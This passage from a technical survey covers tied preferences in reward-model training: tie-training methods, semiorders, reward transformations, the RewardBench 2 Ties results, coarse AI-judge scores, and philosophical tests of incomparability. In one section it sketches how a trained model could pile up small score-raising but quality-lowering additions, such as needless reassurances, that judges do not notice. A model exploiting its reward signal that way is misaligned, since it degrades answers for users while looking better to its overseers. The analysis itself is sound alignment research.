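A large gap also suggests that the two tied responses differ in the features the model relies on most. If spurious differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern as in the ordinary pairs, the expected benefit of training on a tie with gap m is proportional to m·tanh(m/2). The expected benefit is then about 12 times as large for a gap of 2 as for a gap of 0.5.

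The paper also tests a rule that takes more computation, which estimates how much each tie would change the model's reliance on spurious features. In linear models, these estimates were off by about 4% and correctly identified the ties that would increase that reliance. Picking the ties with the largest gaps worked about as well overall, and better in one of the two language-model tasks.

Those tasks were a redesigned hotel test and an emoji test. To make a tie in the hotel test, the developers copied the seven irrelevant details from another hotel into the winner's description. For the emoji test, they took real pairs of one safe and one harmful response and inserted up to eight blue diamonds into each response. The safe response always won and usually had more diamonds. A tie paired the safe response with the same response without its diamonds. Each experiment used 5,000 ordinary pairs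 and 2,000 candidate ties.

| Ties added | Hotels, reversed | Hotels, removed | Emojis, reversed | Emojis, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| 500 with the largest gaps | 92.1% | 92.9% | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

Without ties, the hotel model scored 30.5% with the correlation reversed and 73.4% with it removed. The test with the correlation removed matters because a model that had learned to prefer *worse* irrelevant details would also do well on reversed pairs. With selected ties, the two hotel scores were less than a point apart, so the model appears to have nearly stopped using those details. In the emoji task, the 13-point difference shows that the diamonds still influenced the model.

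Selection reduces the number of ties in the final training run, but the developer still has to make and score all the candidates. Adding ties to a model already trained on ordinary pairs also worked poorly. Continuing its training with all 2,000 hotel ties raised its accuracy on reversed pairs to 80.2%, compared with 95.3% for training from scratch, but also made its scores slightly more sensitive to the irrelevant details.

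### Ties from unrelated prompts

Both methods need pairs that are equal in quality but differ in spurious features, and in the experiments the developers knew which features were spurious. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) make ties without this knowledge. For each prompt, they take pairs of responses to other prompts and label each pair a tie, with a target preference probability of one half. For example, if the prompt asks how to boil an egg, a poem about autumn and a list of train times are equally useless. If the reward model scores the list higher because it is longer, training on the tie corrects this.

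Liu and colleagues also pair relevant responses with irrelevant ones and label the relevant response as the winner. They keep only the new pairs on which the reward model's predicted probability differs from its target by at least 0.2. For a tie, this requires a reward gap of at least 0.85, so the filter resembles the later rule of choosing pairs with large gaps.

Together, the new pairs raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score of a model trained with DPO from 33.5% to 52.5%. Leaving out the ties lowered that score only to 51.7%, did not change the average response length, and slightly raised the MT-Bench score, from 8.31 to 8.44. Most of the benefit came from teaching the reward model to prefer relevant responses.

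*Selective Tie Learning* points out that the theory behind tie training doesn't cover these ties, because responses to different prompts usually differ in more than spurious features. For example, the poem may be well written and the train times full of errors. A tie label then trains the reward model to ignore good writing as well as length, at least when neither response answers the question.

### Why ties lowered scores in another study

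Chen and colleagues found that adding tied pairs to plain DPO lowered its best scores, which seems to contradict these results. Labelling accounts for part of the difference, because they recorded a single winner for each tied pair. If those winners share a feature, the model learns to favor it, which doesn't happen with balanced labels. But their swap test suggests that any such pattern was weak in the summaries, and single-winner labels without a pattern are much like the coin tosses in tie training.

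The choice of test probably matters more. Chen and colleagues measured quality on new examples of the same kind as the training data, where any spurious feature would still have helped to predict the winner. They had no test in which a correlation disappeared or reversed, so they could not have observed the main benefit of training on ties. Training on ties can also reduce accuracy when the correlation holds. In the emoji task, adding all 2,000 ties reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6% when the diamonds followed the same pattern as in training.

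Tie training also relies on the restraining effect of ties that Chen and colleagues observed. Moya and colleagues try to use that effect to limit a model's reliance on spurious features by choosing ties that differ mainly in those features. Chen and colleagues chose tied translations only because their scores were similar, so the two versions may not have differed much in any feature that needed correcting.

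### Ties that hide a real difference

The options in the hotel and emoji ties were constructed to be equal or nearly equal. A human tie label is weaker evidence of equality, because it shows only that any difference was below the judge's threshold for reporting one. Judges with no confidence in an answer can still guess better than chance, as Peirce did, and balanced labels discard the information those guesses would have provided.

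If the missed differences are small and varied, they do little damage. Moya and colleagues tested linear models on near-ties whose average squared difference was 0.1 in each real feature and 5 in each spurious one. Training on ties still sharply reduced the weights on spurious features. When the features are uncorrelated and ties make up 30% of the data, their formulas imply that the weight on quality falls by 4% and the weight on spurious features by 68%. If tied responses differed as much in quality as in spurious features, both weights would shrink equally, and the model would rank responses as it did before.

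Flaws that judges miss repeatedly are more dangerous. Suppose laypeople often call two medical answers equally good when one recommends a harmful dose. The safety of the dose then differs between the responses but doesn't affect the label, just like a spurious feature. If the model had learned from doctors' labels to penalise harmful doses, training on these ties would weaken that penalty. In the two-feature example, 30% ties halved the weight on length, and they would halve the weight on safety if it replaced length in the example.

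Choosing the ties with the largest gaps could make this worse. Suppose there are 2,000 human tie labels, and in 100 of them the labellers missed a serious flaw that the model detected and scored with a gap of 3. If the gaps on the other ties follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, only about five of them will exceed 3. Selecting the 500 ties with the largest gaps would then include all 100 mistaken ones and raise their share from 5% to 20%. This problem could not appear with the invented hotels, because every large gap on a tie there was an error by the model.

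Moya and colleagues reply that ties need not be exact, provided that the responses differ much less in quality than in spurious features. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how unequal the responses can be before the method stops working. They also claim to address only models that learn the wrong lesson from correct labels, not labels that are wrong. Ties from careful judges could reduce a model's reliance on features that impress hasty judges, but they can't correct a flaw that both miss.

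The researchers rightly add that misled judges also harm ordinary preference training. If judges who miss the harmful dose must choose a winner and do so at random, their choices amount to balanced labels. Tie training loses information relative to these forced choices only when unsure judges guess better than chance. Deleting the ties is safer for the medical answers because it leaves the penalty on harmful doses unchanged, but it also leaves the weight on length unchanged.

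### Would slight preferences work better?

A developer who suspects that tied responses differ slightly in quality could ask judges to compare them again and pick the better one. If those judgments were accurate, training on them would increase the model's weight on quality. It would also reduce the weight on length, as long as the shorter response won about half the time.

The researchers who proposed tie training give several reasons to prefer ties to close comparisons. Winners of close comparisons still tend to score slightly higher on spurious features, since these correlate with quality. Ties remove this correlation automatically because their labels are balanced. Close comparisons also teach the model little about quality. When two responses differ in quality by 0.1, a label changes the weight on quality only about a tenth as much as when they differ by 1. Finding the better of two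 nearly equal responses also takes more work.

Their strongest argument is that when quality barely differs, judges are especially likely to decide on some other basis. If judges tend to choose the longer response, a model trained on their labels learns to give length a bonus, whereas balanced labels on the same pairs push that bonus towards zero. The argument is weaker where a second look can show which response is better. A pharmacist who checks the two medical answers will find the harmful dose, and recording a tie would then throw away a reliable label. The better choice therefore depends on how the judges make close decisions, which developers can measure by having experts check a sample. No one has tested the argument by training models both ways on the same pairs.

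Developers could instead look for pairs in which the better response is clearly less attractive in some spurious way, such as a short correct answer beside a long wrong one. Training on each label pushes the spurious weight down more strongly than training on a balanced tie. In the two-feature example, the downward push on the length weight would be about 0.90 if the shorter response was only slightly better, compared with an average of 0.40 for a tie. But the developer has to know which feature to target, and too many such pairs would make the model penalise length. Ties can reduce the weight on features that nobody has identified, if the tied responses happen to differ in them.

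The evidence so far comes from small models and artificial correlations. The largest model, Qwen3-4B, has about 4 billion parameters. In a single run with 500 hotel ties, it scored 62.6% on reversed pairs with the largest-gap rule and 27.2% with random ties. The emoji task used real responses with an artificially inserted spurious feature. Neither tie-training study used ties that people had declared. *TODO* did train on such ties, from arena votes, but tested the result only on more votes from the same source. A more demanding test would plant factual errors in some human-judged pairs, train on the resulting tie labels, and measure whether the model became less sensitive to errors as well as to length.

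## Can a single reward score represent indifference?

Training on a tie moves the two responses' scores towards the same value. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956), Luce showed that indifference doesn't behave like equality. He imagined 401 cups of coffee, the first with one cube of sugar and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, up to five cubes in the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighboring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next. But someone who takes one cube will prefer the first cup to the last.

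Unlike Luce's indifference, equality is transitive, so if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. A reward model that gave equal scores to every pair of cups people can't tell apart would therefore have to give all 401 cups the same score, including the two that anyone can tell apart.

### Semiorders

Let x ≻ y mean that a judge prefers x to y. If neither x ≻ y nor y ≻ x, the judge is indifferent. The preferences form a semiorder if they obey three axioms:

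1. No item beats itself, so x ≻ x is never true.
2. If a ≻ b and c ≻ d, then a ≻ d or c ≻ b.
3. If a ≻ b and b ≻ c, then for any other item d, a ≻ d or d ≻ c.

The third axiom means that if a judge can tell that a is better than b and that b is better than c, no other item can tie with both a and c.

A judge obeys all three axioms if every item has a value u and there is a threshold t such that

x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + t

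Under this rule, a is more than 2t above c in the third axiom, so nothing can be within t of both. In 1958, Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved the converse, that suitable values and a single threshold exist whenever preferences over a finite set of items obey the axioms. One score per response can therefore represent Luce's kind of indifference, as long as comparisons between scores use the threshold. The Rao–Kupper model follows the same rule, with random noise added to each comparison.

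Building the threshold into the scores doesn't work. For example, rounding scores to the nearest whole number gives 0.51 and 1.49 the same score but gives 1.49 and 1.51 different scores.

Counting a tie as half a win for each response doesn't apply a threshold either. Suppose three egg responses have values of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and a judge has a threshold of 1. The judge ties the first with the second and the second with the third, but prefers the third to the first. The tie labels push both smaller gaps towards zero, while the preference label widens the outer gap, which is their sum. With one label per pair, the total loss is lowest when the smaller gaps are 0.76 and the outer gap is 1.51. The reward model then ranks the responses correctly, but it predicts that the better response will get 68% of the votes in each pair that the judge called a tie. A loss based on the semiorder would change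 the gap on a tied pair only if it exceeded the threshold.

### When one score and one threshold fail

A single threshold assumes that all responses are equally easy to judge. A judge might confidently rank three short answers worth 1, 4 and 7, but only be able to place a long technical answer somewhere between 0 and 8. The judge might then tie the long answer with all three short ones, which breaks the third axiom. Representing these preferences requires a range of values for each response instead of a single number. One response then beats another only if its whole range lies above the other's.

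*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models that give each response a distribution of scores. The model samples 32 scores for each response and uses them to estimate how likely one response is to outscore another. If that probability is close to one half, the model can't reliably separate the pair. On helpfulness comparisons from the RMB benchmark, excluding the least certain 30% of pairs raised accuracy from 80.8% to 88.1%. One could also exclude the pairs with the smallest score gaps under an ordinary reward model, so this gain alone doesn't show that a distribution is necessary.

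A distribution of scores could, however, help separate indifference from disagreement. Two responses can be equally likely to outscore each other because both distributions are narrow and centered on the same value, or because both are wide. The widths correspond only roughly to human disagreement. The model's samples fell into separate clusters 37.6% of the time when people's helpfulness ratings of a response were within one point of each other, and 63.2% of the time when the ratings included both low and high ones.

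Some preferences don't fit any set of scores, with or without a threshold. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky offered people gambles that ranged from 7 chances in 24 of winning $5.00 to 11 chances in 24 of winning $4.00. Some participants consistently chose the larger prize between neighboring gambles, where the odds were almost the same, but chose the better odds between the two extremes. Scores can't reproduce this cycle, because each gamble would have to score higher than the next, and the last higher than the first.

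Tversky's participants ignored small differences in one attribute and then decided on another. Labelling instructions can lead people to do the same. For Christiano and colleagues' hopping robot, contractors were told to compare distance first and use height to break ties. If three clips have distances of 10, 9 and 8 and heights of 1, 2 and 3, and a difference of 1 in distance counts as roughly equal, then the second clip beats the first on height, the third beats the second on height, and the first beats the third on distance. Every contractor who follows the instructions will give these circular answers. A Bradley–Terry model trained on them gives all three clips the same score, although nobody called any pair a tie. NVIDIA's instruction to prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied responses could have the same effect.

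### Small differences add up

If the indifference threshold is 1, judges don't notice an edit that improves a response by 0.1. Ten such edits together also go unnoticed, because their total doesn't exceed the threshold. With eleven, the total reaches 1.1 and judges prefer the edited response.

The same happens when each edit makes the response slightly worse. A developer who compares each new version only with the one before it could see eleven ties in a row while quality falls by a noticeable amount. Comparing each version with a fixed earlier one would reveal the decline. Because real judges are noisy, thousands of repeated judgments could also detect a gap of 0.1, but most training pairs get only one judgment.

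Training a language model on the scores has no indifference threshold, because in the ideal case any gap between two responses' scores multiplies their relative probability by e^(gap/β), where β is the drift penalty. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the better response's pre-training probability relative to the other by 2.7, and a gap of 1.1 multiplies it by about 60,000.

This sensitivity is useful if the scores are right, because training can accumulate real improvements that are individually too small to notice. Training can also accumulate errors in the same way. Suppose each needless reassurance in a response lowers its quality by 0.1 but raises its score by 0.1. A judge comparing two responses that differ by one reassurance would have no preference and so no reason to suspect the score. After training, the model might add eleven reassurances, making the response noticeably worse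 while raising its score by 1.1.

The developer can't prevent this by setting every gap below the threshold to zero. As with the coffee, that would give every response in a long chain of near-ties the same score.

### Reducing the reward for further improvement

One proposed correction shrinks the reward gaps between responses that are already good. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Wang, Nagpal and colleagues consider two responses to the same prompt, one that would beat a reference response 99% of the time and another that would beat it 99.9% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their scores are 4.60 and 6.91 above the reference. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by ten. Wang and colleagues object that if the reference is already good, a person would find little difference between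 the two, and a learned reward model probably can't distinguish them reliably.

They replace each score r with

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of the reference. The new score is the log of the probability that the response beats the reference. It follows from treating a response as "good" if it beats the reference, and asking for a language model that produces good responses. In the example, the gap between the new scores is log(0.999/0.99), or 0.009, so training changes the relative probability by a factor of only 1.01.

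The effect on a gap of 0.1 depends on where the pair lies. The table shows how much training increases the probability of the better response relative to the worse one when β is 0.1.

| Score of the worse response | Original scores | Transformed scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 below the reference | 2.72 times | 2.59 times |
| Equal to the reference | 2.72 times | 1.63 times |
| 3 above the reference | 2.72 times | 1.05 times |

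The transformation therefore doesn't act as an indifference threshold. Unnoticeable differences between poor responses keep almost all of their influence, while differences between excellent responses lose most of theirs, even when people can see them.

The factor-of-ten example isn't a near-tie under the Bradley–Terry model either. A gap of 2.31 means judges comparing the two responses directly would choose the higher-scoring one 91% of the time. If they would split evenly, the scores are wrong, and the transformation only reduces the effect of the error. If they would split 91 to 9, they can see the difference but may not care much about it, as with two egg recipes that differ by one misspelled word. The correction makes most sense in the second case, where the gap measures how reliably people choose one response, not how much better it is.

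Wang and colleagues tested the transformation by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful or harmless. For helpfulness, they set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. At the same distance from the starting model, training on transformed scores gave higher win rates than training on the original scores. One of the two automatic judges was trained on the same human preferences as the reward model, so the two may have shared some errors. Win rates don't measure how the trained models treated responses that people consider equal.

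Adding up scores for different qualities can create a tie that people would reject. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Both have the same total Bradley–Terry score. With transformed scores and β at 1, training multiplies the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by 1.8.

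### Testing equal answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, tests whether reward models treat equally good answers alike. Its Ties subset has 102 prompts, each with several correct answers. For example, "red" and "green" are equally correct answers to "Name a color of the rainbow". These ties are transitive, unlike those between cups of coffee, because the answers really are equal in value.

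The Ties score combines two requirements. Every correct answer should score higher than every incorrect one, and the margin between correct and incorrect answers should exceed the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers. The table gives some of Malik and colleagues' results. The overall score is the average of six subset scores, including Ties.

| Model | Overall | Ties |
|---|---|---|
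| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.4 | 67.2 |

A model can do well overall and still be relatively poor at treating equal answers alike. The model with the best overall score was more than nine points behind the top model on Ties. Ties has only 102 prompts, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

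A high score on Ties doesn't show that a model is indifferent between correct answers. Suppose a reward model scores "red" at 5, "green" at 2, the other colors in between, and every wrong answer at −2 or below. The gap between correct answers is at most 3 and the margin over wrong answers is at least 4, so the model meets both requirements. But a gap of 3 corresponds to a 95% chance that "red" beats "green". With β at 0.1, training on these scores would multiply the odds of "red" over "green" by about ten trillion. Arbitrary preferences among correct answers can be smaller than the preference for correct over wrong answers, as the test requires, and still be large enough to eliminate variety.

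The training data made a large difference to scores on Ties. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on two preference datasets. Their best model scored 62.4 with one dataset, 56.0 with the other and 87.6 with both. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the scores were 69.1, 71.1 and 76.4. Neither dataset was designed to teach indifference, and it is unclear why combining them helped Qwen so much more than Llama.

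Further training can also make a model worse at treating equal answers alike. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter scoring model, described in *BiArbiter*, on several tasks, including ranking responses and checking the work of coding agents. The model's Ties score fell from 87.2 to 78.8, while its safety score rose from 73.3 to 78.9 and its overall score hardly changed. The researchers blame a training loss that widens the gaps between scores. They suggest adding a penalty for gaps between equivalent responses, but have not yet tested it. The model's factual accuracy score also fell by 5.7 points, so part of the drop on Ties may reflect a more general loss of ability.

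Some other 2026 results are not comparable with these. *VERA* (2026) reports Ties results for AI judges that pick a single response, and warns that the official score uses margins. A judge that picks "red" is correct whether or not it would rate "green" just as highly. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties subset because the subset doesn't fit the paper's evaluation method.

### Ties from coarse scores

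AI judges can also produce too many ties. When Malik and colleagues asked language models to rate each response separately from 1 to 10, the models often gave several responses the same rating.

Finer scales don't necessarily prevent ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of pairs tied, compared with 16.1% under the dataset's reference scores. Choosing the response with GPT-5's highest score, and breaking ties at random, achieved only 21.0% of the possible improvement over a random choice.

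Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly, with a tie still allowed.

| Result on the same pairs | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference when GPT-5 named a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5 gave both responses the same score when it scored them separately, but the reference scores differed. When it compared the two responses directly, GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9% of those pairs and agreed with the reference in 78.5%. Most of the ties therefore came from the coarse scores, not from an inability to tell the responses apart. Agreement with the reference rose from 66.3% for the smallest gaps in reference score to 94.1% for the largest.

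Direct comparison may produce too few ties. GPT-5 declared ties on 3.9% of pairs, while the reference scores tied on 16.1% of pairs in the main dataset, so GPT-5 was probably naming winners between some equally good responses. The 7,000 pairs also included 500 easy ones in which one response was deliberately unhelpful, which improved the results. In a stricter test that compared every pair among four responses and accounted for the number of tokens, direct comparison did worse than separate scores for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.

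These results matter for datasets that infer ties from an AI judge's scores, as *TODO* did with UltraFeedback. If GPT-4's scores were as coarse as GPT-5's, a direct comparison would have found a preference in many of the tied pairs, and training on those pairs with balanced labels discards it.

### Justified ties and lost distinctions

An AI judge's instructions can also change how often it declares a tie. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* examines judges that favor answers with citations, even when the citations add nothing. Developers often respond by telling the judge to ignore presentation. The study tested five increasingly strict sets of instructions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash.

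In some pairs, the two answers had the same content, but one had citation-like formatting added. The correct verdict is a tie, but with the mildest instructions GPT-5.5 chose the formatted answer in 85.8% of comparisons. Stricter instructions moved the judges towards ties, as intended.

In another set of 100 pairs, one answer was only slightly more specific than the other. At least one of the two human annotators called a tie in 96% of these pairs. The AI judges declared ties in 96–100% of them under the second and third levels of added strictness. According to the study, these ties were justified because people had no clear preference either.

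The strict instructions did more harm when both answers reached the right conclusion but one left out a step in the supporting evidence. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 such pairs. When told to put correctness first, Claude declared a tie in 28.5% of comparisons and DeepSeek in 21.0%. Under the strictest instructions, which explicitly required ties, Claude and DeepSeek chose the better answer only 11–15% of the time, and GPT-5.5 only 2%. The judges were still at least 93% accurate when one answer was plainly wrong, so a test with only obvious errors would have missed the problem.

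The extra ties had little to do with which pairs people found close. Under the correctness-first instructions, Claude declared a tie in at least one of the two presentation orders for 42 of the 100 pairs. People had also called a tie on about 5 of those 42, or 12%, which is hardly more than the 9% expected from a random selection of the pairs.

The judges could still detect the differences. In a two-step procedure, each AI judge first rewrote both answers in a standard format without citations, noting any missing support, and then compared them. The three judges chose the better answer in 97–100% of comparisons. The instructions had mainly changed how large a difference had to be before a judge reported it, as with the observer whose idea of "just noticeable" changed between trials. But the procedure costs more than five times as much as a single judgment, and noting what is missing from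 each answer is already part of judging them.

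## Does indifference of value behave like failing to perceive a difference?

A drinker who is indifferent between two neighboring cups of coffee can't taste the difference between them, while an annotator who is indifferent between the two egg responses can see that only one of them mentions peeling. A semiorder represents both reports of no preference in the same way, although they may have different causes.

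On one view, the annotator is like the drinker. One response is slightly better, but the annotator's impression of quality is too noisy to show which. On the other view, the annotator sees every relevant difference and still has no preference. The strengths of the two responses may balance, there may be no common scale for comparing them, or the annotator may never have formed a preference about egg advice. More judgments or more time should eventually reveal the better response if the first view is right, but there may be no better response to find if the second is.

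### The small-improvement argument

One way to separate the views is to improve one of the tied options slightly and see whether the tie breaks. Ronald de Sousa used this test in 1974 with the example of a woman who is indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000 but still doesn't prefer $1,500 to her virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a later example from Joseph Raz, a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, and Raz thought it would not. Luce had published a version of the argument in 1958, two years after his coffee example, and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

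Let A+ be a slightly improved version of A. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. The judge prefers neither A nor B.
2. The judge prefers A+ to A.
3. The judge does not prefer A+ to B.
4. If the judge valued A and B equally, then preferring A+ to A would mean preferring A+ to B.
5. So the judge does not value A and B equally.

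De Sousa concluded that such options are incomparable. Raleigh replies that the same three judgments support a different conclusion equally well, because someone who thinks a judge with no preference must be indifferent can reject step 4 instead.

A perceptual threshold is enough to make step 4 fail. Suppose the threshold is 1, and A, A+ and a second improvement, A++, have values of 0, 1.1 and 2.2. Each improvement exceeds the threshold, so the judge notices it. If B has a value of 0.6, it is within 1 of both A and A+, and the judge ties it with each of them. But A++ is 1.6 above B, so the second improvement breaks the tie. Any B that ties with both A and A+ must lie between 0.1 and 1, which is at least 1.2 below A++. A semiorder therefore allows a tie to survive one noticed improvement but not two in succession.

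The threshold also limits how often a tie survives the first improvement. If B is exactly as good as A or slightly worse, any improvement the judge notices puts A+ more than one threshold above B, which breaks the tie. So if B is as likely to be slightly worse than A as slightly better, at most half of these ties should survive.

A developer could run this test on the egg responses. Suppose the fuller instruction contains a misspelled word and a repeated sentence, and an annotator ties it with the peeling tip. The developer corrects the spelling, then removes the repetition, and checks that the annotator prefers each corrected copy to the previous one. If the annotator still ties the instruction with the peeling tip after both corrections, a single fixed threshold can't explain the ties. One annotator's answers aren't enough, because judgments are noisy. Under the Rao–Kupper model with a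 threshold of 1, a response that is better by 1.6 still ties 29% of the time.

### Explaining a tie that survives twice

Such a tie would suggest that the options are incomparable or that the judge is weighing several dimensions of value, but other explanations remain. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, gets slightly less creative at each step, and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, and Chang holds that a small step in one dimension can't make two comparable people incomparable. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

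On this account, a tie can persist through several improvements, but a large enough one will break it. Derek Parfit's idea of rough equality has the same implication. Parfit thought some comparisons are imprecise and would remain so even if we knew all the facts. If two options are strictly incomparable, even a very large improvement might not settle the comparison. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* examines versions of the argument that use such an improvement.

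Vagueness is another possible explanation. According to *The small improvement argument* (2008), the argument can't distinguish incomparable options from cases where it is indeterminate which option is "better". The judge may also lack information. For example, a reader who doesn't understand a long technical answer might tie it with a short answer and with two successively better versions of the short answer.

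Noise alone can keep two responses nearly tied after one is slightly improved, because people compare similar things more precisely than dissimilar ones. In Thurstone's model, a comparison is less noisy when the impressions of the two responses are more strongly correlated. Suppose each impression has a standard deviation of 1, and correcting a misspelling adds 0.3 to a response's value. If the impressions of the original and corrected copies have a correlation of 0.99, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.14, and 98% of judges choose the corrected copy. If the response is instead compared with an unrelated one, and their impressions are uncorrelated, the standard deviation is 1.41. The same correction then moves an even vote only to 58%, and a second one moves it to 66%. Judges would notice each correction but still be unsure which of the two different responses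 was better.

A tie could also survive noticeable improvements in a purely perceptual task. If one image is degraded by noise and another by blur, a viewer might notice every small reduction in blur and still be unable to say which image is closer to perfect. So when a tie persists after two noticed improvements, a single threshold can't explain it, but a noisy estimate whose precision depends on the pair being compared still could.

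### Careers, drinks and countries

In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) ran the test on people recruited online. In one experiment, 99 participants imagined choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as an artist, and 42 said that neither was better. When the legal career came with two extra holidays, 33 of the 42 still said that neither was better. Yet 20 of those 33 preferred law with the holidays to law without them. A second group chose between careers at two law firms with different names. Two extra holidays at one firm broke the tie for 85% of the people who had initially preferred neither.

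In a follow-up paper, *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, Reuter and Messerli (2017) asked participants to name two drinks, events, university courses or countries that they could not rank, and then improved one of the two. The table combines both papers' results but leaves out the law firms and a similar choice between two fitness clubs.

| Choice and improvement | Ties that survived | Of these, people who preferred the improved option to the original |
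|---|---|---|
| Lawyer or artist, two extra holidays | 79% | 61% |
| Going out with friends or doing sports, one dollar | 60% | 71% |
| Two drinks, 5% discount | 38% | 29% |
| Two events, 5% discount | 37% | 21% |
| Two courses, 5% discount | 51% | 59% |
| Two countries for one year, a dollar a week | 47% | 33% |
| Two countries for 25 years, a dollar a week | 54% | 52% |

If a judge still calls two options tied after one is improved, we learn little unless the judge sees the change as an improvement. Most people who still called two drinks tied after one was discounted also said that the discounted drink was no better than the same drink at full price. But when other participants were asked only to compare the same drink with and without the discount, 85% preferred the discount. Some people may have repeated their earlier answers out of habit, and others may have used "neither better nor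 worse" to mean that the difference was too small to matter. Reuter and Messerli suggest that people take small improvements more seriously when the decision is important, although the difference in results between staying one year and staying 25 could be due to chance.

Multiplying the two columns gives the share of ties in which the person recognized the improvement but kept the tie. It ranges from 8% for events to 48% for careers, so it never exceeds the limit of one half that a single threshold allows. For careers, twenty people recognized the improvement and kept their tie, and at most nine recognized it and broke their tie, so at least 69% of those who recognized it kept their tie. With so few people, this could still be chance. The limit also assumes that people who reported a tie did not lean towards art.

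A third experiment by Messerli and Reuter gives stronger evidence against a single threshold. They asked 71 people who had tied a legal career with one in architecture how many extra holidays a particular one of the careers would have to offer before they chose it. The average answer was 9.1. Yet for most people, two holidays had been enough to decide between law firms. If the threshold was worth no more than two holidays in both cases, four should have been enough to break any tie. The evidence is indirect, because different people answered the two questions, and some may have asked for more holidays than they needed. But the gap is large, and it suggests people are much less precise when comparing different careers than when comparing similar jobs.

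The answers also suggest that some participants who reported a tie had a preference. Messerli and Reuter randomly assigned participants to say how many extra holidays it would take for them to choose law, or how many for architecture. The average was 11.4 for law and 7.0 for architecture, a difference too large to be chance. If holidays are equally valuable in both careers, participants leaned towards architecture by about 2.2 holidays while reporting no preference. This resembles Peirce's better-than-chance guesses when he had no confidence. But participants might have thought that a busy lawyer would benefit less from each holiday.

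Messerli and Reuter instead conclude from this experiment that the careers are roughly comparable. They argue that if the careers were strictly incomparable, people would choose only for the sake of the holidays, so those who valued holidays more would ask for fewer. They found almost no correlation (−0.07) between how much people valued holidays and how many they asked for. But rough comparability should also predict a negative correlation, because if a person needs a fixed amount of extra value to break a tie, they need fewer holidays when each is worth more to them. With 71 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.17, so the data also don't rule out a moderate negative correlation.

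Some philosophers have proposed the coin toss as another test, holding that it is reasonable between equal options but inappropriate in a hard choice. Reuter and Messerli found no such difference. For courses, 52% of people whose tie remained after the discount accepted a coin toss, compared with 56% of those whose tie had broken. The importance of the choice mattered more. About 75% accepted a coin toss to choose where to live for a year, but only 50% accepted one to choose where to live for 25 years. Willingness to toss a coin therefore doesn't show that a person considers two options equal.

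### Paying to postpone a choice

Economists have looked for options that people can't compare by letting them delay a decision at a small cost. Someone who values two options equally has no reason to pay for a delay. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, used this method with lotteries and concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete", meaning that people sometimes neither prefer one option nor value both equally.

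Paying to wait is good evidence against the options being equal in value, but it doesn't rule out noise. A person with an unclear impression might pay for more time because they expect to decide better. *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021) describes an experiment that reduces this problem. In it, 282 people saw 50 menus based on six pairs of popular £10 gift cards. One group had to choose at least one card from each menu, while the other could pay a little to avoid or delay the choice. Waiting brought no new information about the cards, though people could still use the time to think.

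The option to wait also changed the choices that people did make. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues compared a group that had to choose among real goods with one that could defer for a small cost. The second group's choices were generally more consistent, and a model with incomplete preferences explained its behavior better than standard rational choice did. If annotation works the same way, a skip button would make the remaining labels more consistent, but the dataset would lose the near-ties. If some of the goods were similar, however, people might have deferred because they could not detect which was better.

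### Time and noise

The diffusion model, a standard model of quick decisions between two options, makes the role of noise more precise. A judge gathers evidence over time, and the running total drifts towards the better option while fluctuating at random. The judge answers when the total reaches one of two boundaries. Let v be the drift, which is larger when the options differ more, and let a be the distance between the boundaries, which is larger when the judge is more cautious. If the judge starts midway and the random fluctuations have unit variance, then

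P(choosing the better option) = σ(a·v)

average decision time = (a / 2v) · tanh(a·v / 2)

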